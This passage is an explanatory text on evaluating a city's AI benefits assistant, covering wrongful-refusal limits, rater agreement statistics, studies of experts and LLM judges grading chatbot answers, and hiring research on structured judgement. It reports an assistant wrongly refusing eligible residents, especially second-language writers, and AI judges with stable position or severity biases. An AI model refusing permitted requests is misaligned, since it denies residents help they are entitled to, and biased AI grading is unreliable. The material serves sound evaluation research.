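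Under **minimum limits**, the assistant is rejected because its wrongful refusal rate for second-language writers is above 3%, and no other score can compensate. With one fewer wrongful refusal in that group, the rate would be 1.7% and the assistant would pass.

A written argument would lead to approval with conditions. The 95% interval for second-language writers runs from 0.9% to 11.4%, so the trial can't show whether the true rate is above or below the limit. The assistant passed the stored questions, but these may be easier than real conversations. Under Srivastava's rules, the claim that the rate is acceptable would be unresolved. The city could still offer a restricted service if it had a tested safeguard that stopped wrongful refusals from reaching residents.

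For example, a caseworker could approve every refusal before the resident sees it. To test this safeguard, the city could plant 100 wrongful refusals among genuine ones and count how many the caseworkers stop. If they stopped 97, the city would have reasonable evidence that the safeguard works, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. With the safeguard in place, a resident who asked at eleven at night would have to wait until morning for a refusal. Because the city's scope statement requires all tests to be repeated when the human checks change, the restricted service would have to begin as another trial.

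The written argument fits this evidence best because it treats two refusals among 60 people as too little information for a clear pass or failure. But it also gives officials the most room to argue for a launch they already want. The city can limit this by choosing its rule, and the safeguards that would justify a restricted launch, before the trial. If it waits until after seeing all three decisions, officials can choose the rule that gives the answer they prefer.

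## Do different assessors reach the same result?

The city's assistant missed a minimum limit because it wrongly refused 2 of 60 second-language writers. If another caseworker had graded one of those answers as sensible caution, the assistant would have passed. The verdict can therefore depend on who grades the transcripts, so the city needs to know how closely its graders agree.

### Measuring agreement

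The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree, but it can be misleadingly high when most cases are easy. Suppose two caseworkers grade the same 200 transcripts and each marks 10 as wrongful refusals, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 190 transcripts, or 95%. If each had marked 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%, because both would have left most transcripts unmarked.

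Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the two caseworkers, κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. People often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. In this case kappa reflects the caseworkers' agreement more accurately than the 95% figure, because they both marked only 5 of the 15 transcripts that at least one of them marked.

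For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Scores vary partly because some answers are better than others, and partly because raters differ in strictness or apply the scale unevenly. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the answers:

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(everything else)]

On one common scale, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good and anything higher is excellent. These labels are only conventions, and researchers apply them differently.

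The ICC also depends on the answers being rated. If all the answers are about equally good, even careful raters will get a low ICC, because there is little real variation to detect. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, showed this for a related coefficient by simulating a grader that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. The grader's reliability ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied.

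### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether experts agree about chatbots' answers on mental health. They wrote messages from imaginary users, with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 answers from four language models. Without knowing which model had written which answer, three psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. The psychiatrists used a detailed rubric and, like the annotators in NIST's ARIA pilot, calibrated their judgements first.

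Agreement between raters was poor on every factor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers (how clearly the chatbot stated its limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Across all factors, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers.

Answers about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed about most. Their scores were on average 0.598 points from their shared mean for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. (The paper says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but its figure for answers that might reinforce hallucinations is slightly higher, at 0.602.) An assessor most needs dependable scores on suicide and self-harm, because a bad answer could lead to a death.

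In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks. One first considered whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could fail by driving people away. The third stressed cultural context and wanted chatbots to state their limits explicitly.

These outlooks explain the scores for boundaries well. The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The safety-minded psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the safety-minded psychiatrist gave a 4.

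Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is a matter of principle, and doubt that more calibration would remove it. The evidence for this is strong on boundaries but weaker elsewhere. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so it is unknown how much their scores would have changed on a second reading. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on the harm scales in one place and higher scores as more harmful in another, so it is unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strictest on boundaries considered the answers unusually dangerous or unusually safe.

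### Diabetes advice and security controls

A study of diabetes advice produced almost the same overall figure. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, collected 144 answers from a chatbot and 144 from clinicians to questions about patients' glucose readings. Three of six senior diabetes clinicians scored each answer without knowing who had written it. The ICC for overall quality was 0.272 for one rater and 0.529 for the average of three. (Guo and colleagues call 0.272 "fair", though it would be poor on the scale above.)

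Clinical accuracy had the lowest ICC of the six qualities, at 0.087, while empathy and practical usefulness shared the highest, at 0.324. This is surprising because accuracy seems the most factual of the six. One possible reason is that most answers were reasonably accurate, leaving little variation to detect.

Some of the overall agreement also came from the gap in scores between the chatbot's answers and the clinicians' answers. The chatbot's averaged 4.37 and the clinicians' 3.58, which increased the variation between answers. The ICC was only 0.154 among the chatbot's answers alone and 0.045 among the clinicians'. The clinicians who scored the answers were therefore much better at telling the two groups apart than at agreeing on which answers within a group were best. Their scores could support a comparison of average quality, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular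 answer was good enough.

Agreement was higher in a study of AI security. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). The controls included limits on how often people can send requests and published ways to report a vulnerability. The second assessor could use only a fixed list of files for each control.

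The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. Given how often each assessor used each score, they would have agreed in 32% of cases by chance, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or 0.41. This version of kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, but in 11 of the 12 disagreements the scores were only one level apart. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It is 0.58 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between scores, and 0.73 if it grows with the square of the distance. If a report gives only one of these figures, agreement on the same 30 cases can look mediocre or good depending on which one it gives.

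The sample is small, so the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. In half of the 18 matches, both assessors gave a 0, usually because they had found no evidence of the control. They agreed on only 9 of the other 21 cases.

### Why documents may be easier to score than conduct

An assessor who scores a document can often check whether a file exists. The security assessors disagreed most where a project described a practice but had no file showing that anyone followed it. Huang and colleagues settled unclear cases by keeping the lower score.

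Raters who score a chatbot's response have to imagine how a person will react to it. One psychiatrist pointed out that the same response might help one patient and harm another, and that two raters may picture different people. The consequences may also take years to appear. Even a rubric that defines "empathy" in detail may not specify which reader the raters should imagine.

The studies differ in their subjects, scales and statistics, so they don't prove that documents are easier to assess. Documents can also be ambiguous, as practitioners found when they tried to apply the AI Act's terms to their own systems. Assessors may also learn little from a document about what happens in practice. For example, two assessors could agree that the city has a complaints procedure without finding out whether anyone answers complaints.

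### Averaging raters, and the ceiling on validity

If raters' errors are random, averaging several raters cancels out some of the errors. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

rₖ = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For the three psychiatrists, this gives (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525. To reach 0.80, the researchers would need 11 such raters for the pooled scores and 42 for boundaries alone.

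Reliability also limits validity. Suppose the researchers want the scores to predict how much each answer helps its reader, and that they could measure this outcome perfectly. The highest correlation they could expect is the square root of the scores' reliability:

| Raters | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.269 | √0.269 ≈ 0.52 |
| Average of three | 0.525 | √0.525 ≈ 0.72 |

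Random errors in the scores are unrelated to the outcome, so they can only weaken the correlation between scores and outcome, which limits how high it can be. Errors in measuring the outcome lower this limit further. Even reliable scores may be unrelated to the outcome.

Both formulas assume that each score is a true value plus a random error, and that errors are unrelated to the true value, to the outcome and to one another. Spearman-Brown also assumes that the raters are equally good and measure the same thing. If the psychiatrists share a blind spot, adding colleagues with the same training will make the average more stable but won't correct the blind spot.

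The ICC used here also counts differences in strictness as error, which is right if different people score different answers. If one person scores them all, a constant strictness doesn't affect the correlation, so the ceiling could be higher than 0.52. The scorer's strictness would still affect how many answers fell below a pass mark.

### When raters disagree on principle

Averaging makes less sense when raters disagree about what a good answer is. If one psychiatrist gives an answer 4 for boundaries because it recommends professional help, and another gives it 2 because it doesn't say that it comes from an AI, the average is 3, which neither believes is right. The average also depends on who is on the panel. Two lenient raters and one strict one would produce 3.3, while one lenient and two strict would produce 2.7. Jafari and colleagues regard averaging as a policy choice because it determines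 which mistakes a system makes and who bears the risk.

Two of the city's graders could disagree in the same way about whether the answer "you may not qualify, please call the office" is a wrongful refusal. Averaging their grades would count it as half a wrongful refusal, which is hard to defend to either grader.

Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their outlook before they start, keeping ratings from experts with different outlooks separate, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for closer human oversight. This preserves useful information, but the city still has to decide whether to launch, so it needs one standard that all graders apply, even if some would have chosen another.

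The city could find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking each grader to rescore 50 transcripts a few weeks later without seeing their earlier scores. If graders often contradict themselves, much of the disagreement is probably noise, and averaging should help. If they repeat their own grades but differ from each other, the city should ask them for their reasons before averaging.

### How consistent are AI judges with themselves?

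Many evaluators now use a language model to grade answers because it is cheaper than a panel of experts. The same model can grade the same answer differently on different runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same material three times each. They measured the agreement between each model's runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. They treat 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement. When the models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the models chose the better of two conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56.

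Newer models can be much more consistent. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), three models each rated answers to about 30 questions three times. Each model's agreement with itself was measured by Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings. It was 0.76 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7. The 2025 study used different tasks and statistics, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models.

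A total score can also stay stable while the individual verdicts behind it change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with GPT-4.1's version fixed and its setting for random variation at zero. When Yorke repeated the test unchanged, the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point out of 100 because changes in the two directions mostly cancelled out. If the city's AI judge behaved like this, repeated grading would give about the same rate of wrongful refusals each time but a different list of residents to telephone.

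The outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exactly even, but on only about 5% of those where its score strongly favored one side. The city could therefore have a person check the cases that the judge scores as closest to even.

Evaluators can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. When Yorke asked for a verdict without any reasoning, outcomes changed on only 5.6% of prompts between runs, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Haldar and Hockenmaier switched off random variation in Qwen 3 so that it would repeat its verdicts on summaries. Its accuracy was 79.2%, compared with an average of 79.4% for single runs with variation. A majority vote over three varied runs was slightly more accurate, at 80.6%.

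### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Kappa and the ICC compare graders only with one another, so they cannot detect a mistake that all the graders share. If every caseworker who grades the city's transcripts graded by last year's income limit, they could agree on every case, with a kappa of 1, and still miss every resident whom the assistant wrongly refused by applying the same limit.

AI judges can have stable biases of this kind. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Repeating the test would expose this bias only if the order of the answers were swapped.

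*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single score per essay, and the other three needed two. Yet on average the most lenient judge scored essays 30 points above the human reference, and the harshest scored them 189 points below it. Averaging repeated scores from the harshest judge would make the result more precise, but it would still be far too low.

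With a pass mark of 600, another severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, measured against the human reference. Sunkavalli corrected the judge's average severity using 100 human-scored essays, which cut these false failures to 10%. But the corrected judge wrongly passed 16% of all the essays, so it still wasn't safe to use alone.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent opinions either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that one automated judge made on a medical benchmark. Three other AI judges gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous agreement among AI judges is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent judges would be.

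Judges can also agree because they all overlook the same detail. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit preserved the relevant meaning, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit altered that meaning. They were especially likely to miss edits that made a claim more definite. Such a judge might give "you may not qualify" and "you do not qualify" the same grade, even though the resident is more likely to stop trying after reading the second.

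The city has an advantage over the psychiatrists because questions about benefit rules usually have a right answer. It could have a specialist work out the correct grades for 100 transcripts, mix these in with the rest, and separately count the wrongful refusals that a grader misses and the sound answers that a grader marks as refusals. Zhu did something similar with Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked short science answers against lists of required points. The model gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points but overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Its reliability coefficient was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 a perfect grader would have got on those answers, so the coefficient did not show that nearly all the model's mistakes gave undeserved credit.

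## Does structure make the overall judgement more valid?

Whole assessments can agree with one another and still be wrong, just as graders can. To find out whether structure makes verdicts more accurate, researchers need to compare the verdicts with correct answers.

People who recommend structure usually make three claims at once, and each needs its own kind of correct answer:

| Claim | What would count as a correct answer | How the city could check |
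|---|---|---|
| Structure makes assessors look at the right things | The harms that later occur | See which harms found after launch were on the list before it |
| Scoring the parts before forming an overall impression reduces error | A later outcome, for cases that people judged both ways from the same evidence | Compare early impressions and delayed judgements with the audited error rate |
| Combining scores by rule beats combining them by intuition | A later outcome, for cases where a rule and a person combined the same information | Compare the formula's verdicts and the panel's with the audited error rate |

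The studies of tools for finding harms showed that some tools help people list more harms, but they did not show that the listed harms occurred. Most of the evidence on validity therefore concerns scoring and combining, and most of it comes from studies of hiring.

### Why ethical conclusions are the hardest to check

An employer can compare an interview score with how well the person does the job a year later. Similarly, the city can audit conversations after launch to check a forecast such as "the assistant will wrongly refuse fewer than 3% of eligible residents". But it has difficulty checking the conclusion that the assistant is acceptable.

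One difficulty is that the city sees outcomes only for the assistants it launches, so it never finds out whether one it rejected would have worked well. Employers have the same problem with applicants they turn away, and hiring researchers have long disputed the statistical corrections for it.

The outcome may also depend on someone's opinion. Hiring studies usually measure job performance by asking supervisors, who don't fully agree with one another. Caseworkers who audit the assistant may disagree too.

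The most serious difficulty is that an ethical conclusion rests partly on values, which later events can't prove right or wrong. The city in the earlier example had to choose between instructions that caused 26 wrongful refusals a month, mostly among second-language writers, and instructions that caused 40, spread evenly. A year of records could confirm both numbers without showing which choice was right. The city can check whether its reasons are consistent, for example whether it tolerates in one service an error rate that it condemned in another, and it can ask residents whether they accept those reasons. But neither check provides a correct answer to compare the conclusion with, so the research below applies to the factual forecasts inside an ethical conclusion and has little bearing on the values.

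### The mediating assessments protocol

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a procedure that Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed for big business decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor. People rate individual aspects of the decision before they discuss the decision itself. Each rating is called a mediating assessment.

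The protocol is meant to counter three habits: people form impressions that are tidier than the facts, they form them quickly but revise them slowly, and they give some facts the wrong weight, as when an interviewer assumes that a tall man with a deep voice is a leader. If the city's panel first saw a demonstration in which the assistant was warm and fluent, some members might interpret every later test result more favourably.

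For the city, the protocol would run like this:

1. Before seeing any results, the panel chooses a handful of aspects to rate, such as wrongful refusals, equal treatment, privacy, clarity and the chance to appeal. It puts any make-or-break aspect first.
2. A different person studies each aspect and rates how strongly the evidence on it favours or opposes a launch. They ignore how important the aspect is and what colleagues found about the others.
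3. The panel meets and takes the aspects one at a time. Members first consider each proposed rating alone, then discuss it and accept or change it.
4. Nobody argues for or against the launch until all the ratings are on display, unless a fact emerges that would rule it out whatever the other ratings were.
5. The panel discusses the assistant as a whole and votes.

The protocol uses numbers because people can read a word such as "strong" as praise or as doubt, depending on their existing impression of the case. For recurring decisions, it recommends rating by comparison. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol keeps a list of dozens of founders it has met and asks whether a new founder belongs with the best of them or in the second quartile. The city has too few assistants for such a list, but it could keep a set of graded transcripts and ask graders which ones a new answer most resembles.

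The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman was serving in the Israeli army. Interviewers there gave each recruit one overall rating, which was a poor predictor of who would do well. Kahneman had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating was also useful if interviewers made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

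There is much less evidence for the protocol itself. Members of the venture firm said it saved time and had led to several better investments, but according to the article, quantitative effects "will take years to assess". The firm had no comparison group, and people who have just adopted a method tend to notice its successes.

### Structured and unstructured interviews

In a structured interview, every applicant answers questions chosen in advance and the interviewer scores the answers on set scales. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an impression. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, combined 245 correlations from 86,311 people. They found that how well interviews predict an outcome depends on the questions, how the interviewer conducts the interview and which outcome it is.

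An influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that such figures were generally too high. Its estimates of 0.42 and 0.19 are both lower, but the gap between them is wider.

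If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews means that the higher-scoring of two random applicants is the better worker about 64% of the time. The correlation of 0.19 for unstructured interviews gives about 56%, and a coin toss would give 50%. Structured interviews therefore rank applicants more accurately, but they still put about 36% of pairs in the wrong order.

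The dispute is about how to correct for the applicants whom employers never hired. Suppose a firm interviews 100 applicants and hires the 20 with the highest scores. Those 20 have similar scores, so the correlation between their scores and their job performance understates how well the interview would separate all 100. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers tested people who already had the job, and the firm had usually chosen them by other means. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that earlier reviews wrongly applied the same large adjustment to these studies.

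Critics replied that hiring can narrow the range of scores among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues accept that this is possible, but calculate that it matters only if the firm originally hired no more than about one applicant in ten, using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the new test. They consider that implausible for the average study. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) had earlier re-estimated the validity of both kinds of interview from the 1994 data with different corrections, including one for unpublished studies. The exact size of the advantage therefore depends on assumptions that can't be fully tested with the data.

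The validity of structured interviews varies widely between settings, with the middle 80% running from 0.18 to 0.66. At the lower end, a structured interview predicts no better than an average unstructured one. Sackett and colleagues suspect that some employers build their procedures with less care. A city that fills in a template in an afternoon therefore shouldn't expect the average benefit.

The comparison also can't show which part of structure gives structured interviews their advantage. It could come from better questions, from scoring the answers separately or from adding up the scores by rule. There is some support for the claim about looking at the right things, because the methods that predict best tend to be specific to the job, such as structured interviews and tests of job knowledge (0.40). The figure for general mental ability is 0.31, and 0.23 in studies from this century.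 By analogy, a test made of residents' real questions should be more informative for the city than a general benchmark, though nobody has established this by correlating both with harm after launch.

Structure may also reduce unfairness. In *Structured interviews*, a commentary on the new estimates, Huffcutt and Murphy welcomed the finding that structured interviews disadvantage racial groups less than other strong predictors do. The average gap between Black and White applicants' scores was 0.23 standard deviations in structured interviews and 0.32 in unstructured ones.

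### Combining scores by rule or by intuition

Psychologists have compared rules with intuition for decades. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two methods. In clinical combination, a person reaches a judgement by thinking the information over, perhaps with colleagues, whereas in mechanical combination the judgement comes from a fixed procedure such as an equation.

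This research isolates the effect of combining better than the interview studies do. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, included only studies in which the expert had access to essentially the same information as the formula, or to more. They found 25 samples in 17 studies:

| Outcome | Correlation when a rule combines the information | Correlation when experts do |
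|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts somewhat less well for another. When Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this as strictly as they could, the formula's advantage over intuition disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though intuition wasn't better for any of them. Individual studies can still favour intuition. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later results, compared with 0.54 for the rule.

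Experts lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent. An interviewer may give great weight to past achievements for one applicant and hardly any for the next. Earlier studies found that these changes in weighting add little or nothing to accuracy on average, although in principle they could reflect real insight. A formula built to imitate an expert's past judgements usually predicts better than the expert, because it applies the expert's own weights every time.

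The advantage extends beyond hiring, but it isn't universal. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) reviewed studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, which combines information by a rule, was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) call it a robust finding that rules match or beat holistic combination, but note that practitioners seldom use them.

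The mediating assessments protocol, by contrast, has people score the parts separately but leaves the final step to intuition, without explicit weights. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony argue that executives reject formulas and that a formula may miss ways in which the criteria affect one another. The army result suggests that delayed intuition can add something to an average, but it is a single case, and the broader research gives little reason to expect intuition to add much. The city could have the panel record its verdict next to the formula's result and require a written reason when the two differ. After enough decisions, it could see whether departing from the formula had helped.

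### Forecasts that can be scored

When data are scarce, governments often ask experts for estimates. Structured expert judgement is a formal way of doing this. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues require questions with clear practical meanings, answers that can be tested against events, and a thoroughly documented method that others can trace and repeat and that guards against common biases.

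Their own method is the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The city could use it to ask how likely it is that an audit of the assistant's first three months will find a wrongful refusal rate above 3%. Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best estimate. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss the reasons, with a facilitator. Afterwards each gives a second estimate anonymously, so that nobody has to defend a position or defer to the boss. A formula, often a simple average, combines these second estimates, so the group doesn't have to agree.

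Forecasts like these can be scored. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one expert gives a probability of 0.8 that the audit will find a rate above 3%, another gives 0.3, and the rate does exceed 3%, they score 0.04 and 0.49. Lower is better. One question proves little, since a good forecaster will sometimes be unlucky, but an average over many questions shows whose forecasts deserve attention.

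Hanea and colleagues tested the protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people each used the protocol to answer at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. Most questions resolved within a year.

Experts on these methods disagree about how to combine the forecasts. Some would give more weight to people who have done well on questions with known answers. Others doubt that lasting differences in skill are large enough to measure, and equal weights often do well. Experts also disagree about whether forecasters should discuss their answers, because discussion can lead people to copy one another. Hanea and colleagues argue that what people learn from discussion outweighs this risk, and cite an analysis of the tournament data. Agreement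 alone is not evidence of accuracy, since groups that use the older Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous answers over several rounds, often converge without becoming more accurate.

### How far does this carry over to AI assessment?

The hiring results apply best to grading individual answers. A caseworker who grades 600 transcripts is like an interviewer who sees 600 applicants, since the cases are similar and the grader can learn the right answers from a specialist. The city could therefore have graders record separate judgements, such as whether the income limit is right, whether the assistant invites an application and whether it offers a caseworker, and combine them by a fixed rule.

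Launch decisions are a much poorer fit, partly because there are so few of them. If the city had assessed 12 AI systems and found a correlation of 0.44 between its scores and later performance, the 95% interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.81, so the scores might predict performance very well or not at all. Kuncel and colleagues answer a similar objection about small employers by pointing out that an employer without local data can take a rule's weights from published research or from the averaged opinions of several experts. The city could use experts, but it has no comparable body of research showing which test results predict harm from an AI system. A rule based on expert opinion would make its decisions more consistent, but any gain in accuracy would depend on whether the experts had picked the right things to measure.

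Outcomes can also be slow to appear. An audit can count wrongful refusals within weeks, but a fall in applications may take a year to show, and by then the city may have replaced the model. Structured forecasting handles this better than a single verdict because the city can break a launch decision into many small questions that resolve soon. But someone who forecasts next month's error rate well may have no special insight into slow or rare harms, such as residents losing the habit of asking a caseworker.

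Critics of rules say that a formula goes out of date when a job changes, while an expert can adapt. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the dimensions of job performance have been stable for decades, and that a formula with outdated weights still works reasonably well unless one of the weights should have switched from positive to negative. We can't assume the same stability for AI systems, and it is easier to imagine a weight needing to switch. Passing many questions to a caseworker might count in favour of a weak assistant that would have answered them badly, but against a strong one that could have answered them well. After a major change of model, the city should recheck the rule itself as well as the scores that go into it.

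### Experiments on splitting a judgement

A few experiments test splitting directly. Their terminology is a nuisance, because "holistic" means something different in almost every paper.

Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, assume that evaluators score attributes separately and that a rule combines the scores. They ask how to divide the scoring among evaluators. In "holistic allocation", each evaluator scores every attribute of a few applicants, while in "segmented allocation", each scores one attribute of many applicants. If the city were comparing ten suppliers, one evaluator could grade all the results from two suppliers (holistic) or only the privacy results from all ten (segmented).

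Graders who see more cases should have a better idea of what is normal. To test this, Wang and colleagues told 200 online workers that 1,000 applicants had scores between 0 and 300. Half the workers saw five scores and half saw twenty, and everyone guessed which fifth of the applicants each score belonged to. The average error was 1.14 fifths for those who saw five scores and 0.84 for those who saw twenty. The task tests only how well people judge where a score ranks, since the workers were given the scores and didn't have to assess the applicants themselves.

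In simulations, it was more efficient to give one person the whole case. That person can stop early if an applicant does badly on the first attribute, with little loss of accuracy when the attributes are closely related.

The results on bias are mixed, and a simple version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose two evaluators are looking for the best applicant. Each applicant has two attributes of equal quality, and half the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group. One evaluator gives everyone in that group a zero.

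- If each evaluator takes half the applicants, they miss the best one 25% of the time. This happens when the best applicant belongs to the group (a half) and goes to the biased evaluator (another half).
- If each evaluator takes one attribute for everyone, every member of the group loses half their total. The best of them can then win only by being more than twice as good as the best applicant outside the group. If the chance of that is q, the evaluators miss the best applicant with probability 0.5 − q.

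Splitting is therefore fairer to the best applicant only if q is above 25%. Otherwise it exposes every applicant to a little of the bias and makes the final choice worse. When the biased evaluator is unfair on only one of the two attributes, splitting does at least as well under the same assumptions.

Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, tested whether splitting a database query into parts helps people find mistakes in it. A language model can turn a question such as "What were last year's average sales per region?" into a query that runs without errors but answers a different question. Their system cuts a long query into short blocks and states what each block should do. A person checks the blocks one by one and rejects the query if any are wrong.

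Twenty students who knew the query language each checked one whole query and one that the system had split into blocks. They caught the error in 4 of 11 faulty cases with whole queries and in 10 of 11 with blocks, and they accepted all six correct queries either way. With only 11 cases each, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 65% for whole queries and from 62% to 98% for blocks. Checking faulty queries in blocks took nearly twice as long (a median of 931 seconds against 486), partly because students kept checking after they had found the fault.

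Splitting might help only because it makes people look more often. The researchers tested this with an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 305 queries, of which 243 were wrong:

| How the model checked each query | Errors caught | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Once, as a whole | 61 (25.1%) | 6 |
| As a whole, as many times as there were blocks | 83 (34.2%) | 6 |
| Block by block | 97 (39.9%) | 8 |

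Looking repeatedly accounts for more than half of the gain, and splitting accounts for the rest. Where the system cuts the queries seems to matter less. Splitting them into the same number of blocks at random permitted places caught 39.1% of the errors.

Checking whole queries still caught 13 errors that checking block by block missed. In one query, an early step kept some rows without a match, and a later step turned each of them into an extra line in the result. Each step looked right by itself. Smaller blocks also caused more false alarms. With about eight blocks per query, three AI models caught 27 to 35 percentage points more errors than with whole queries, but accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct queries.

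### When the list leaves something out

Splitting an answer into parts can also make a judge worse. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked AI judges whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or didn't support a candidate answer. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported. Some judges split the candidate answer into claims and checked each one. Others used a rubric to judge the whole answer. A third group split the reference answer and checked whether the candidate answer covered each part.

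On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts, the whole-answer rubric beat splitting the candidate by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points for all four models. Splitting the candidate lists the claims an answer makes but not those it omits, and GPT-4.1 classified only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete with this method. Splitting the reference lists what a full answer should contain, and it beat the rubric by 12.5 to 21.25 points for the three models tested with it. Doing both kinds of splitting scored between the two and used the most text.

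The result didn't hold on TruthfulQA, where wrong answers repeat popular misconceptions. There, splitting the candidate into separate claims was slightly more accurate than using the rubric for all four models, and the difference was clear for two of them. Checking claims one at a time suits a test where the error to find is a false claim.

In a small follow-up, Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and was more lenient about omissions, which changed nine labels. The judges' verdicts stayed the same, but splitting the candidate now beat the rubric by one or two answers for all three models tested, and splitting the reference came last. The counts are tiny and come from one person's labels, but they show that a study can favour a method through its choice of what counts as a correct answer.

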